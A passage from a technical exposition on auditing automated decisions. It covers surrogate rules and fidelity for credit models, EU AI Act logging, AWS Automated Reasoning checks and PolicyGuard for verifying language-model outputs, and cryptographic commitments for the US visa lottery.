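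Even when the lender uses the right person's data, the correct score is hard to determine. An applicant with a score of 0.31, meaning a 31% risk of default, either repays or doesn't, and neither result shows that the score was wrong. The lender can test the model only on groups. Of 1,000 borrowers with a score of 0.31, about 310 should default, and if only 150 do, the model overstates the risk. But this lender refuses everyone above 0.25, so its records contain no evidence on whether those applicants' scores were right. To get some, it would have to lend to a few of them anyway or obtain repayment data from lenders that did.

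### Rules extracted from a trained model

Extracting rules from an opaque model after training can make it more readable. One program feeds the model many applicants and stores the outcomes. A second program searches for a short set of rules that reproduces those outcomes, such as "refuse if debt exceeds 40% of income and the applicant has been in their job for less than a year". This set of rules is called a surrogate model. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes several methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs, and stresses that the surrogate remains distinct from the model it imitates.

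The usual measure of the resemblance is fidelity. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) defines it as

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

where $B$ is the opaque model, $E$ the extracted rules, $x_i$ the data of applicant $i$ and $L$ a measure of performance. If $L$ is 1 when the two outcomes match and 0 when they differ, fidelity is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model agree. Whether anyone repaid their loan doesn't enter the formula, so rules can be highly faithful to a bad model.

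Rules with a fidelity of 95% give the wrong outcome for 500 of 10,000 decisions. These errors may also fall mainly on one group. For example, 400 of them might concern the 1,000 applicants who recently moved to the country.

| | Established residents | Recent arrivals | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors in the rules | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Fidelity | 98.9% | 60% | 95% |
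| Refused by the model | 1,800 (20%) | 600 (60%) | 2,400 |
| Refused according to the rules | 1,800 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 2,000 |

In this example, the rules approve 400 recent arrivals whom the model refused, while their errors about established residents cancel out. An auditor who read only the rules would conclude that the lender refuses both groups at the same rate, when it actually refuses recent arrivals three times as often. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* shows that whether an explanation preserves a model's degree of fairness depends more on differences in fidelity between groups than on overall fidelity. A lender that reports fidelity should therefore report it separately for each group it can identify.

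Rules extracted from a credit model can reproduce its decisions without capturing the reasons for them. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is how closely the predictions agree, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the predictions are produced. Suppose a model relies on postcodes, and in the lender's data people in certain postcodes also have low incomes. Extracted rules that mention only income could match nearly every decision and still give the wrong reason. One test of internal fidelity is to rank the input variables by importance in the model and in the rules, then compare the rankings. The paper deals with models that combine many decision trees, and finds that no test of internal fidelity yet exists specifically for rules extracted from them.

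An agency could use extracted rules to write explanations for people like CK. Before sending one, it could check that the rules and the model agree about that person, which would remove the 500 plainly wrong explanations. It would still be doubtful whether the rest met the CJEU's standard, because the rules are only a surrogate for the procedure the agency "actually applied".

### Logs, descriptions, predictions and causes

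A lender may say that it can explain its model and mean any of several things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it on a credit model |
|---|---|
| The log is faithful | Rerun the stored inputs and compare the scores |
| A few rules describe past decisions | Count the logged decisions they cover and match |
| The rules hold for new applicants | Compare them with the model on new data |
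| A factor caused the refusal | Change only that factor and rerun the model |

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, measured properties like these separately, though on simulated control tasks rather than loans. In the main task, a software agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. Liu trained eight agents independently, logged every step, and sorted each of the four sensor readings into four ranges, which gives 256 possible situations. A rule entered an agent's list if, in a given situation, the agent had taken the same action at least eight times and at least 70% of the time.

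Rerunning more than 1.1 million recorded steps reproduced each one exactly. When Liu altered one entry in a copy of a log, the checking program rejected the copy at that entry. The descriptions were also short, with a log of nearly 100,000 steps yielding a list of 100 to 145 rules.

The rules did less well in new runs. On average they covered only 47.7% of an agent's steps, and where they applied, they matched the agent's action 88.7% of the time. Multiplying these averages suggests that the rules correctly described only about 42% of the agents' steps. Fidelity measured only on covered steps does not reflect this shortfall, so an auditor should ask how many decisions a reported fidelity figure excludes.

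Liu also compared two of the agents. Their lists had 77 situations in common and gave the same action in all of them. Yet on 10,000 new states the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, almost exactly what one would get by always guessing each agent's more frequent action. This may be because four ranges per sensor are too coarse, so two agents can share a rule for a situation and still differ on most of the states within it. A lender would make the equivalent mistake if it concluded from similar extracted rules that this year's model treats applicants the same way as last year's.

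To test causation, Liu used a different system, in which one program sends a message and another must act on it. The receiver chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message and 50.3% with a shuffled one. Because only the message changed, this is good evidence that the message caused the choice. The test did not cover the balancing agents, so no single system in the paper went through all four tests. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to credit models.

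One of Liu's failures resembles the problem of the refused applicants. In another version of the training, he forced the agents to follow their own extracted rules and updated the rules every 50 runs. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps where the agent had to follow a rule. None of the eight agents dropped a rule, because they never tried the alternative. The rules covered 76.1% of steps in new runs, but they matched the agents' own preferences less often than before (67.6%).

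### Scoring models short enough to read

A lender can avoid the problem of fidelity by using a scoring model that people can read in the first place. Many lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for a few characteristics. An invented example, in which the lender refuses anyone with five points or more, might be:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---:|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 4 |
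| Debt above 40% of income | 3 |
| Less than one year in current job | 2 |
| Customer for at least five years | −2 |

The applicant from the decision record owes 45% of their income and has been in their job for eight months. With no missed payments and no history with the lender, they score 3 + 2 = 5 points and are refused. After four more months in the job, they would score 3 points and get the loan. The derivation now starts from the applicant's data, and the explanation the CJEU suggested follows from simple addition. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a model like this, CK could have checked the claim of equal weighting herself.

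Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and that a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary. She also argues that readable models can be as accurate as others when the data consist of meaningful variables, as in lending. Rudin and colleagues tested this in 2018 on home-equity credit data released by the scoring company FICO. Their model, which groups the variables into subscales and adds up the results, was about as accurate as neural networks.

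Other results favour more complex models. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*. Several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, which is fairly readable. Combinations of many different models did particularly well. Even a small gain can matter to applicants as well as to the lender's profits. If an opaque model classifies one more person in a hundred correctly, some of those people will get loans that a scorecard would have refused them.

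Readable models face other objections. Competitors can copy a published scorecard, and applicants can learn to satisfy it without becoming more likely to repay. A readable rule can also be unlawful, as Robodebt showed. A scorecard's points, like an opaque model's weights, may come from data that leave out refused applicants.

A lender can also let extracted rules make the decisions. Fidelity then no longer matters, because there is no hidden model to describe, and the lender only has to compare accuracy. Liu tried this by combining the rules of all eight agents. The combined rules kept the pole balanced for 206 steps on average, whereas averaging the agents' networks reached the maximum of 500. In a second task, swinging up a jointed arm, rules extracted from the agents' preferred actions needed about 142 steps on average, while the networks acting on the same preferences failed to finish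 within 500.

The evidence is too mixed to say that a readable model is always as accurate as an opaque one. But the accuracy gap on credit data seems small enough that an agency should have to demonstrate it on its own applicants before using it to justify an opaque model. The CJEU held in CK's case that complexity doesn't relieve a company of the duty to explain.

### What the AI Act adds from December 2027

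The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then, a large company that violates them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A scorecard whose points people set entirely by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, although the GDPR would still apply.

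The automatic logging that Article 12 requires has to be possible throughout the system's lifetime. As Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains, the article names three purposes for the logs but no format. They have to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the companies that use the system monitor its operation. Only for remote biometric identification does the Act list minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the database searched. For a credit scorer, it leaves open whether a log must contain any of the following:

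- the applicant's data as the model received them
- the score and the version of the model
- the threshold and the version of the rule
- the explanation sent to the applicant
- the name of anyone who reviewed or overrode the result

A log without the model version could satisfy the wording of Article 12, but nobody could use it to reproduce a score. Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs. The Help Net Security article argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed, but its author is developing a tool that signs log entries. Many auditors would presumably still give some weight to an unsigned log that agrees with the bank's other records.

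Technical standards could specify the missing fields. Two were still drafts in April 2026: the European prEN 18229-1, which covers logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970, which covers AI system logging. Lenders that build their logging systems before the final versions appear have to choose the fields themselves and may need to change them later.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks can store them with the records they already keep under financial regulation. Six months is short compared with the time it takes to challenge a score. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. For CK, more than five years passed between the first court's decision and the CJEU's ruling.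 Someone who learns of a bad score seven months after a refusal might find the log gone, even though everyone complied with the Act's minimum.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will often apply instead. Article 86 may matter most where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. If the deployer is a bank that gets its scores from an agency, it is in the position the CJEU described in OQ's case, where the bank has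 the score but no explanation of how it was produced. The bank would need a contract requiring the agency to supply the reasons along with the score.

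## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: language models that translate policy into logic

A chatbot's answer about a leave or refund policy is easier to audit than a credit score, because the auditor can compare it with the policy. A solver can make the comparison once the policy and the answer are translated into logic. Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold Automated Reasoning checks, a service that uses language models for both translations. It is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. The service resembles the system that checked CalFresh notices, but companies can apply it to their own documents and run the checks while a chatbot is in use.

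### From a staff handbook to a finding

A company first uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, such as a staff handbook. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how language models then extract variables, such as an employee's length of service, and encoded rules that connect them. The service links each rule to the statements behind it. It also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. (AWS calls this a fidelity report, but it doesn't measure fidelity in the sense used for credit models.)

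Someone who knows the policy reviews the rules, using scenarios from the solver to help judge whether they are right and sample questions with answers to test whether the translation works. The company then saves a fixed, numbered version of the rules and attaches it to the chatbot.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts taken as given) and claims. The solver compares the claims with the rules and returns findings. The service doesn't block anything, so the company's own software has to decide what to do with the answer.

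AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a rule on parental leave as an example:

```
IF isFullTime AND tenureMonths > 12
THEN eligibleForParentalLeave
```

A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translation is:

```
premises   isFullTime = true; tenureMonths = 18
claim      eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

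Since 18 is more than 12, the claim follows from the rule and the finding is VALID. If the chatbot had said no, the finding would be INVALID. If the employee had mentioned only that they work full-time, a "yes" would omit the condition about length of service, and the finding would be SATISFIABLE. That finding would include one scenario in which the answer is true, such as 18 months of service, and one in which it is false, such as 8 months.

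Now suppose the chatbot says yes to a full-time employee who has given their service as eight months. This should be a violation, but the finding is again SATISFIABLE because the rule, like the CalFresh income limit, covers only one side of the threshold. To catch the error, the policy needs a second rule:

```
IF NOT (isFullTime AND tenureMonths > 12)
THEN NOT eligibleForParentalLeave
```

| Full-time employee's service | Chatbot's answer | First rule only | Both rules |
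|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | yes | VALID | VALID |
| 18 months | no | INVALID | INVALID |
| 8 months | yes | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
| not mentioned | yes | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

Most people who read that employees qualify after 12 months would assume that others don't. A language model may leave that assumption out of the encoding, so the tests should include someone who doesn't qualify.

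### The seven results

| Result | Meaning | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | the claim follows from the rules and premises | send the answer |
| INVALID | the claim contradicts them | block or rewrite it |
| SATISFIABLE | the claim could be true or false, depending on unstated facts | add the missing condition or ask the user |
| IMPOSSIBLE | the premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | look for a contradiction in the question, then in the rules |
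| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | too few of the translations agree | compare them, then ask the user or improve the variables |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | some or all of the text doesn't fit the variables | add variables or treat that text as unchecked |
| TOO_COMPLEX | the text or the policy exceeds the processing limits | shorten or split it |

The first three results correspond to the verdicts comply, violate and undecidable. The solver has to rule out IMPOSSIBLE first, because any claim follows from contradictory premises. The last three mean that the service couldn't reliably translate or process the text, so they are not verdicts on the answer.

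An answer can contain several claims, each with its own finding, and the overall result is the worst finding. AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than INVALID, so the overall result can hide a proven violation, and an auditor needs to see every finding.

A VALID result also covers only the parts of the text that the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim might count as valid. The finding would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but someone would have to read that list to catch the problem.

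### Requiring three translations to agree

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues first posted Amazon's paper on the service, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, in November 2025. The results below come from a later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

To reduce translation errors, three language models translate the same exchange independently, and a solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. If an employee says they have worked for two years, two models might write tenureMonths = 24 and the third tenureMonths = 2. The first reading then has a confidence of 2/3, which is below the paper's default threshold of 3/3, so the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

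For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They created faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They checked each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions. Language models had encoded the policies as rules, which nobody had corrected.

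An answer counts as certified if the result is VALID. The paper defines soundness as

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrongly certified answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

| Method | Valid answers certified | Other answers certified | Soundness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One translation | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 98.4% |
| Three translations, all in agreement | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 99.4% |
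| Three language models as judges, all in agreement | 366 of 1,131 (32.4%) | 30 of 558 (5.4%) | 98.2% |

The strict setting exceeds 99% soundness but fails to certify 85.1% of valid answers. Requiring agreement removes most of the wrong certificates but also nearly half of the correct ones, so the share of certificates that are wrong falls only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

Soundness also depends on how many faulty answers the chatbot gives. If 1% of its answers are faulty, a program that certifies everything has a soundness of 99%. A program that certifies nothing always scores 100%. The paper acknowledges that the measure rewards abstention and, to balance it, also reports the share of valid answers that are certified. The researchers chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. An auditor looking at a certificate wants to know how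 likely that certificate is to be wrong, which soundness does not measure.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On the benchmark, the strict setting detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy across all decisions was 42.4%. The announcement came out three months before the paper and doesn't name a test, so its figure may come from another measurement. But a buyer could easily take it to mean that the service recognizes 99 of 100 correct answers, which the published results don't support.

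### Correcting the rules by hand

An and colleagues also measured how much a person can improve the encoded rules, using the airline Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by refusing a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline prevented from boarding. The language models encoded both parts but didn't connect them:

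```
IF flight operated AND passenger did not travel THEN NOT refund
IF passenger was denied boarding                THEN refund
```

When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that they could get a refund, the result was IMPOSSIBLE because the two rules contradict each other in this case. The conflict at least drew attention to the mistake. Catala avoids such conflicts by letting a programmer mark the second rule as an exception to the first. Another passage allows a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether this applies to people who travelled anyway, and only the airline can settle that question.

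The corrections took several hours. On 62 test answers, they raised the share of valid answers certified from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong certificates from two to none. Only 18 of the 62 answers were faulty, however, and a service that wrongly certified one faulty answer in ten would have about a 15% chance of certifying none of the 18. The team had also used about two thirds of the tests while correcting the rules.

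A company can also have the chatbot rewrite uncertified answers using the findings. For example, it might change "yes" to "yes, if you have worked here for more than 12 months". On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting increased the share of certified answers from 9% to 46%. The same service gave the feedback and graded the result, so some of the 46% may be wrongly certified. On the ConditionalQA benchmark, up to ten rounds of rewriting led the service to certify an answer to one of 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer.

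### Errors in 10,000 answers

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 chatbot answers, of which 1,000 break the policy, and the service wrongly certifies 1% of those. With 14.9% of compliant answers certified, the counts are:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Break the policy | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Comply | 1,341 | 7,659 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,351 | 8,649 | 10,000 |

Only 0.7% of the certificates are wrong, so the auditor could reasonably check a small sample of them. But 11.4% of the uncertified answers break the policy, compared with 10% of all answers. The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from a missing certificate, and 7,659 compliant answers still need another check. Even at the 45.5% rate for the corrected refund policy, 4,905 compliant answers would still need one.

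An error rate of 1% among violations is also much stricter than 99% soundness. With 10,000 answers, 99% soundness allows 100 wrong certificates, or one in ten of the 1,000 violations. The benchmark's measured error rate of 1.8% among violations would result in 18 wrong certificates.

The individual findings could help the auditor decide where to start, since an INVALID answer deserves attention before an ambiguous one. But the benchmark scores group together all results other than VALID, so they don't show how often an INVALID finding is right.

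### How a wrong translation passes the solver

If a language model had written "<" instead of ">" in the first parental leave rule, the encoded rule would grant leave to full-time employees with less than 12 months' service. It would still be grammatical and free of contradictions. If the chatbot told a full-time employee with eight months' service that they could take leave, the solver would reason correctly from the wrong rule and the finding would be VALID.

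A test may not reveal this. If the employee doesn't mention their length of service, a "yes" is SATISFIABLE under both versions of the rule. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies encodings that give the same solver result as a reference encoding without being logically equivalent to it. The paper proves that a detector given only the solver's result can do no better than chance on such pairs.

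One possible remedy is a round-trip check, in which a language model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on Texas traffic and wildlife statutes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. When the versions differed, a model diagnosed which translation had gone wrong, and the system repaired it and tried again, up to three times.

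| Rules and model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 | 128 of 150 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 | 66 of 77 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 | 60 of 76 |

The encoded rules may have improved less than these figures suggest. For the traffic rules, Claude located the error in the last translation in 55% of its diagnoses. Repairing that translation changes only the version used for comparison, not the original encoding.

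More fundamentally, the solver compares the first and third translations with each other and never with the original text, so it can't detect an error that the later translations preserve. If the first translation wrongly contains "<", an accurate translation back into English reads "less than 12 months", and an accurate third translation contains "<" again, so the two versions match and the error passes. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs when the first translation drops a condition. A round trip can still expose a rule that is hard to translate, because its versions tend to differ.

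The study's other checks also suggest that the signal is weak. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation after repair. It flagged 9% to 24% of the rules that passed and 14% to 46% of those that failed as unrelated or contradictory, depending on the model and the statute. One of the researchers read 25 encodings without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor defect. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor defects. A failed round trip is therefore a reason to read the rule again, but often nothing is wrong with the encoding.

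Singh and colleagues instead trained a language model to judge whether an encoding matches a text. During training, a solver determined the correct answer by comparing each encoding with a reference in both directions. The team also added deliberately damaged encodings, such as ones with reversed comparisons or altered constants. Once trained, the model needs only the text and the encoding.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct encoding above a randomly chosen flawed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

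| Method | 950 encodings | Smaller set of 488 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned judge | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.863 | – |
| Round trip | – | 0.578 |
| Solver result only | 0.500 | – |

About a third of the 950 encodings came from texts that also appeared in the training data, but the judge still scored 0.955 without them. This is good evidence that a model can find many flawed translations if it reads the original text. But the judge is itself a language model, so its verdicts lack the certainty of a proof. "Correct" here also means equivalent to a chosen reference, which may contain a mistake.

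### Why several translations share one mistake

In Amazon's service, each of the three models translates the original exchange, so an error by one usually produces a disagreement. If each model erred independently on 10% of texts, all three would be wrong on only 0.1%. But if all three made the same error on 5% of texts, at least 5% of the translations could be wrong despite full agreement.

The models receive the same variables and descriptions as well as the same text. AWS recommends describing tenureMonths as the number of complete months an employee has worked. Someone who has worked for 12 months and three weeks qualifies under the policy because they have worked for more than 12 months. But they have only 12 complete months, so the encoded condition, which requires more than 12, is false. All three models would follow the description and agree with full confidence. With both leave rules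 in place, the wrong answer "no" would be VALID.

Models can also tend to read ambiguous text the same way. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model formalize each of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines five times. The versions were not equivalent for 12 of the requirements, including one with a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, where they differed on whether the limits themselves are permitted. When all five versions agree, the requirement may be clear, or the model may have produced the most common reading each time. Open-textured terms carry the same risk, since three models might all interpret "reasonable notice" as 30 days.

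The three translations also test only the exchange with the chatbot. They all rely on the same encoding of the policy, so a reversed comparison in a rule affects every answer, whatever the confidence score. All three translations supported each of the ten wrong certificates on Amazon's benchmark. If the benchmark's labels are correct, either the models made the same mistake or the encoded policy was wrong.

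### Narrow questions and fixed rules

PolicyGuard, a system from Fujitsu, gives the language model a smaller task during each review. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested it on non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep information secret. Language models first turn a company's guidelines into encoded rules and write a yes-or-no question for each condition. When a contract arrives, a model answers the questions from the relevant clauses and supplies the supporting text, and a solver combines the answers. The model's task during review is close to answering the questions that the reduce algorithm leaves open.

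One rule flags contracts that define confidential information too broadly. In shortened form:

```
Q1  Does the definition cover written information?
Q2  Must written information carry a confidentiality mark?
Q3  Does the definition cover oral information?
Q4  Must someone confirm oral information in writing?
Q5  Does the contract waive marking altogether?

IF (Q1 AND NOT Q2) OR (Q3 AND NOT Q4) OR Q5
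THEN non-compliant
```

Suppose a contract covers both written and oral information and requires marks on documents, but has no rule about confirming conversations. The answers are yes, yes, yes, no and no. The answers to Q3 and Q4 make the contract non-compliant, and a lawyer can look up the clause behind each answer.

Fujitsu's team applied 95 guidelines to five real contracts and compared the 475 results with decisions verified by the company's legal team. PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases, but marking every case compliant would have been right in 86.5%, so the F1 score for finding violations is more informative. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 on that measure, while the best of four methods that asked the same model for a direct decision scored 42.9. Averaged over the contracts, PolicyGuard found about 81% of the violations, and about 68% of its warnings were correct.

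PolicyGuard's decisions were also stable, with 97% staying the same across ten repeated runs. It was right in all ten runs for 92.1% of the decisions, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting. However, a stable answer can still be wrong, and the study covers only one company's guidelines and one type of contract.

PolicyGuard still depends on language models to formalize the guidelines. The team tested each rule on a passage that should trigger it, which reveals rules that miss a violation but not rules that are too broad. Reviewers found one rule that was too broad and simplified its formula. In another case, a question about whether information had to carry a mark included the words "at the time of disclosure", which added a deadline the policy didn't contain. They corrected the question without changing the formula.

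The search for relevant clauses is another weak point. If it misses the clause that requires documents to be marked, the model may answer no to Q2 and the rule will produce a false warning. This resembles negation as failure in the nationality program.

### What each system leaves for an auditor

| | Automated Reasoning checks | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's contribution to each check | premises, claims and a list of untranslated text | yes-or-no answers with supporting text |
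| Evidence for the result | supporting or contradicting rules, with the policy version | the triggered rule and the contract clauses |
| Sign of an uncertain translation | confidence score and competing translations | different answers in repeated runs |
| What the auditor has to compare | the exchange with its translation, and the rules with the policy | each answer with the contract, and the rules with the guidelines |

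For VALID answers, AWS recommends logging the supporting rules and a scenario in which the claim is true, and describes these as mathematically verifiable proof. But a scenario shows only that the claim can be true. An auditor also needs the premises and the claim to repeat the proof, and the original exchange to judge the translation into logic, where AWS itself expects errors. A company should log all of these, along with the untranslated text, the confidence threshold, every version of a rewritten answer and the version the user finally received.

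The policy version in the log helps an auditor only if its content stays fixed. AWS's numbered versions can't change, but a company can also attach an editable draft to its chatbot. If the company edits the draft in May, an auditor may not be able to tell which rule applied to an answer the chatbot gave in April.

PolicyGuard's answers are easier for a lawyer to check because each one concerns a single point in a clause. Its report describes the violations it found, so a company that keeps only the report has little evidence for the contracts that passed. To check those, an auditor would also need the answers for the rules that weren't triggered. The record should also show when a person sets a finding aside. In one of Fujitsu's cases, a rule correctly flagged a clause, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract. They recorded an exception and left the rule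 unchanged for future contracts.

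## The US visa lottery: proving that a committed rule was applied

An auditor can check a chatbot's answer by reading the policy and the conversation. People who enter the US diversity visa lottery can read the law that governs the draw, but they can't see the other applications, which are private, or watch the program run. They have to trust that the State Department draws the winners at random, which it failed to do in 2011.

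### A randomizer that didn't randomize

The lottery distributes 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The law requires the visas to be issued "strictly in a random order". For the 2012 lottery, the State Department received almost 15 million petitions in the 30 days from 5 October 2010. The regulations prescribe three steps. Software numbers each region's petitions, roughly in the order they arrive. A computer then puts those numbers in random order, and the department selects petitions from the top of the list. It selects 100,000, twice the number of visas.

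The State Department put the results of the 2012 visa lottery online on 1 May 2011, and applicants soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days. About 22,000 winners had seen their results by the time the department closed the website on 5 May. Its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the results because of a "computer error" and announced a new draw from the original entries.

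The appeals court judgment, *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), explains the error. A new program was supposed to carry out the second step, but it selected petitions in the order the database had stored them. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October. The other 2% won because the database left gaps when petitions arrived very quickly, then filled those gaps with later petitions.

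According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), the department's tests of the new computer program confirmed only that each region had the correct limit and that the total number of winners was right. A program that takes the first petitions in each region would pass both tests. One contractor wrote, tested and installed the new program without the department's independent testing team. It replaced a commercial statistics package that had worked for years.

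Most of the first-draw winners who sued to keep their places were not selected in the second draw. The D.C. Circuit upheld the annulment because the first draw had violated the regulation and because reinstating its winners would have been at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

The current legal dispute is instead about an order to open registration for the 2027 lottery. Registration was still closed on 2 November 2026, while the government appealed, according to the National Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026).

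### Why publishing the code would not be enough

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the lottery to explain what they call procedural regularity, which means that an authority decides every case under the same rules, set in advance. They break it down into four conditions:

- The authority applies the same rule to everyone.
- It fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
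- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs.

Publishing the lottery's source code would not prove all of these. The software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners even if nobody had cheated. An official could also rerun the draw until a friend won. With 100,000 winners from 15 million petitions, that would take about 150 attempts on average, ignoring regional limits.

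Publishing the applications would help, but applicants want to keep even the fact that they applied private. Winners may face reprisals from people who see a win as evidence of secret work for the United States. Replacing names with numbers would protect them, but the department could then assign a winning number to a favoured person after the draw.

### Committing to a program

Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The agency computes

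$$C = H(P, k)$$

where $P$ is the program, $k$ is a long random number that the agency keeps secret, and $H$ is a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. (Hash chains use the same kind of function.) The procedure has three steps:

1. The agency finishes the program and chooses $k$.
2. It publishes $C$ well before the draw, for instance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
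3. If a court later demands the program, the agency hands over $P$ and $k$. The court recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with $C$.

If the agency changes even one character of the program, the fingerprints will not match. In practice, nobody can find another program and another random number that produce the same $C$, so the agency can't substitute a different program after seeing the applications. Nobody can work out the program from $C$ either.

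The random number $k$ matters most when the secret is short. If the agency committed to a single digit without $k$, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all ten digits and see which one matched.

An agency can still commit to nonsense or claim to have lost $k$. Everyone would know it had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file.

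### A seed that the agency can't choose

A program can make a random draw repeatable by calculating all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. Someone who chose the seed alone could rig the draw, so the seed should combine a number from the agency with one from a public source, such as a televised drawing of balls.

Suppose a miniature lottery has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and one visa. The agency secretly chooses the digit 7 and publishes a commitment to it. At a public ceremony, someone then rolls a ten-sided die and gets 6. The program adds the two digits and takes the last digit of the sum. Since 7 + 6 = 13, entry 3 wins.

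Whatever digit the agency has committed to, each of the ten possible rolls produces a different winner, so a fair die gives every entry a one in ten chance. The agency must commit to its digit before the roll, because otherwise it could pick any winner it liked. It must keep the digit secret until after the roll, because if it announced the 7 beforehand, whoever ran the ceremony would know that a loaded die showing 8 would give the visa to entry 5. The agency also has to assign the entry numbers and commit to them before the roll.

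The method fails if the agency and the people running the ceremony collude. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in random numbers from several sources, including independent organizations and the applicants themselves. One honest contributor is then enough to keep the result random, as long as nobody can change their number after seeing the others.

### What a zero-knowledge proof states

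An outsider still has to trust that the agency used the program it committed to. The agency could prove that it did by revealing the program and the applications, but then they would no longer be secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

Suppose Lina has entry 5 in the miniature lottery. Before the roll, the agency published $C_P$, a commitment to its program, $C_x$, a commitment to her application, and $C_a$, a commitment to its secret digit. It now sends her the result "not selected" with a proof of the following statement:

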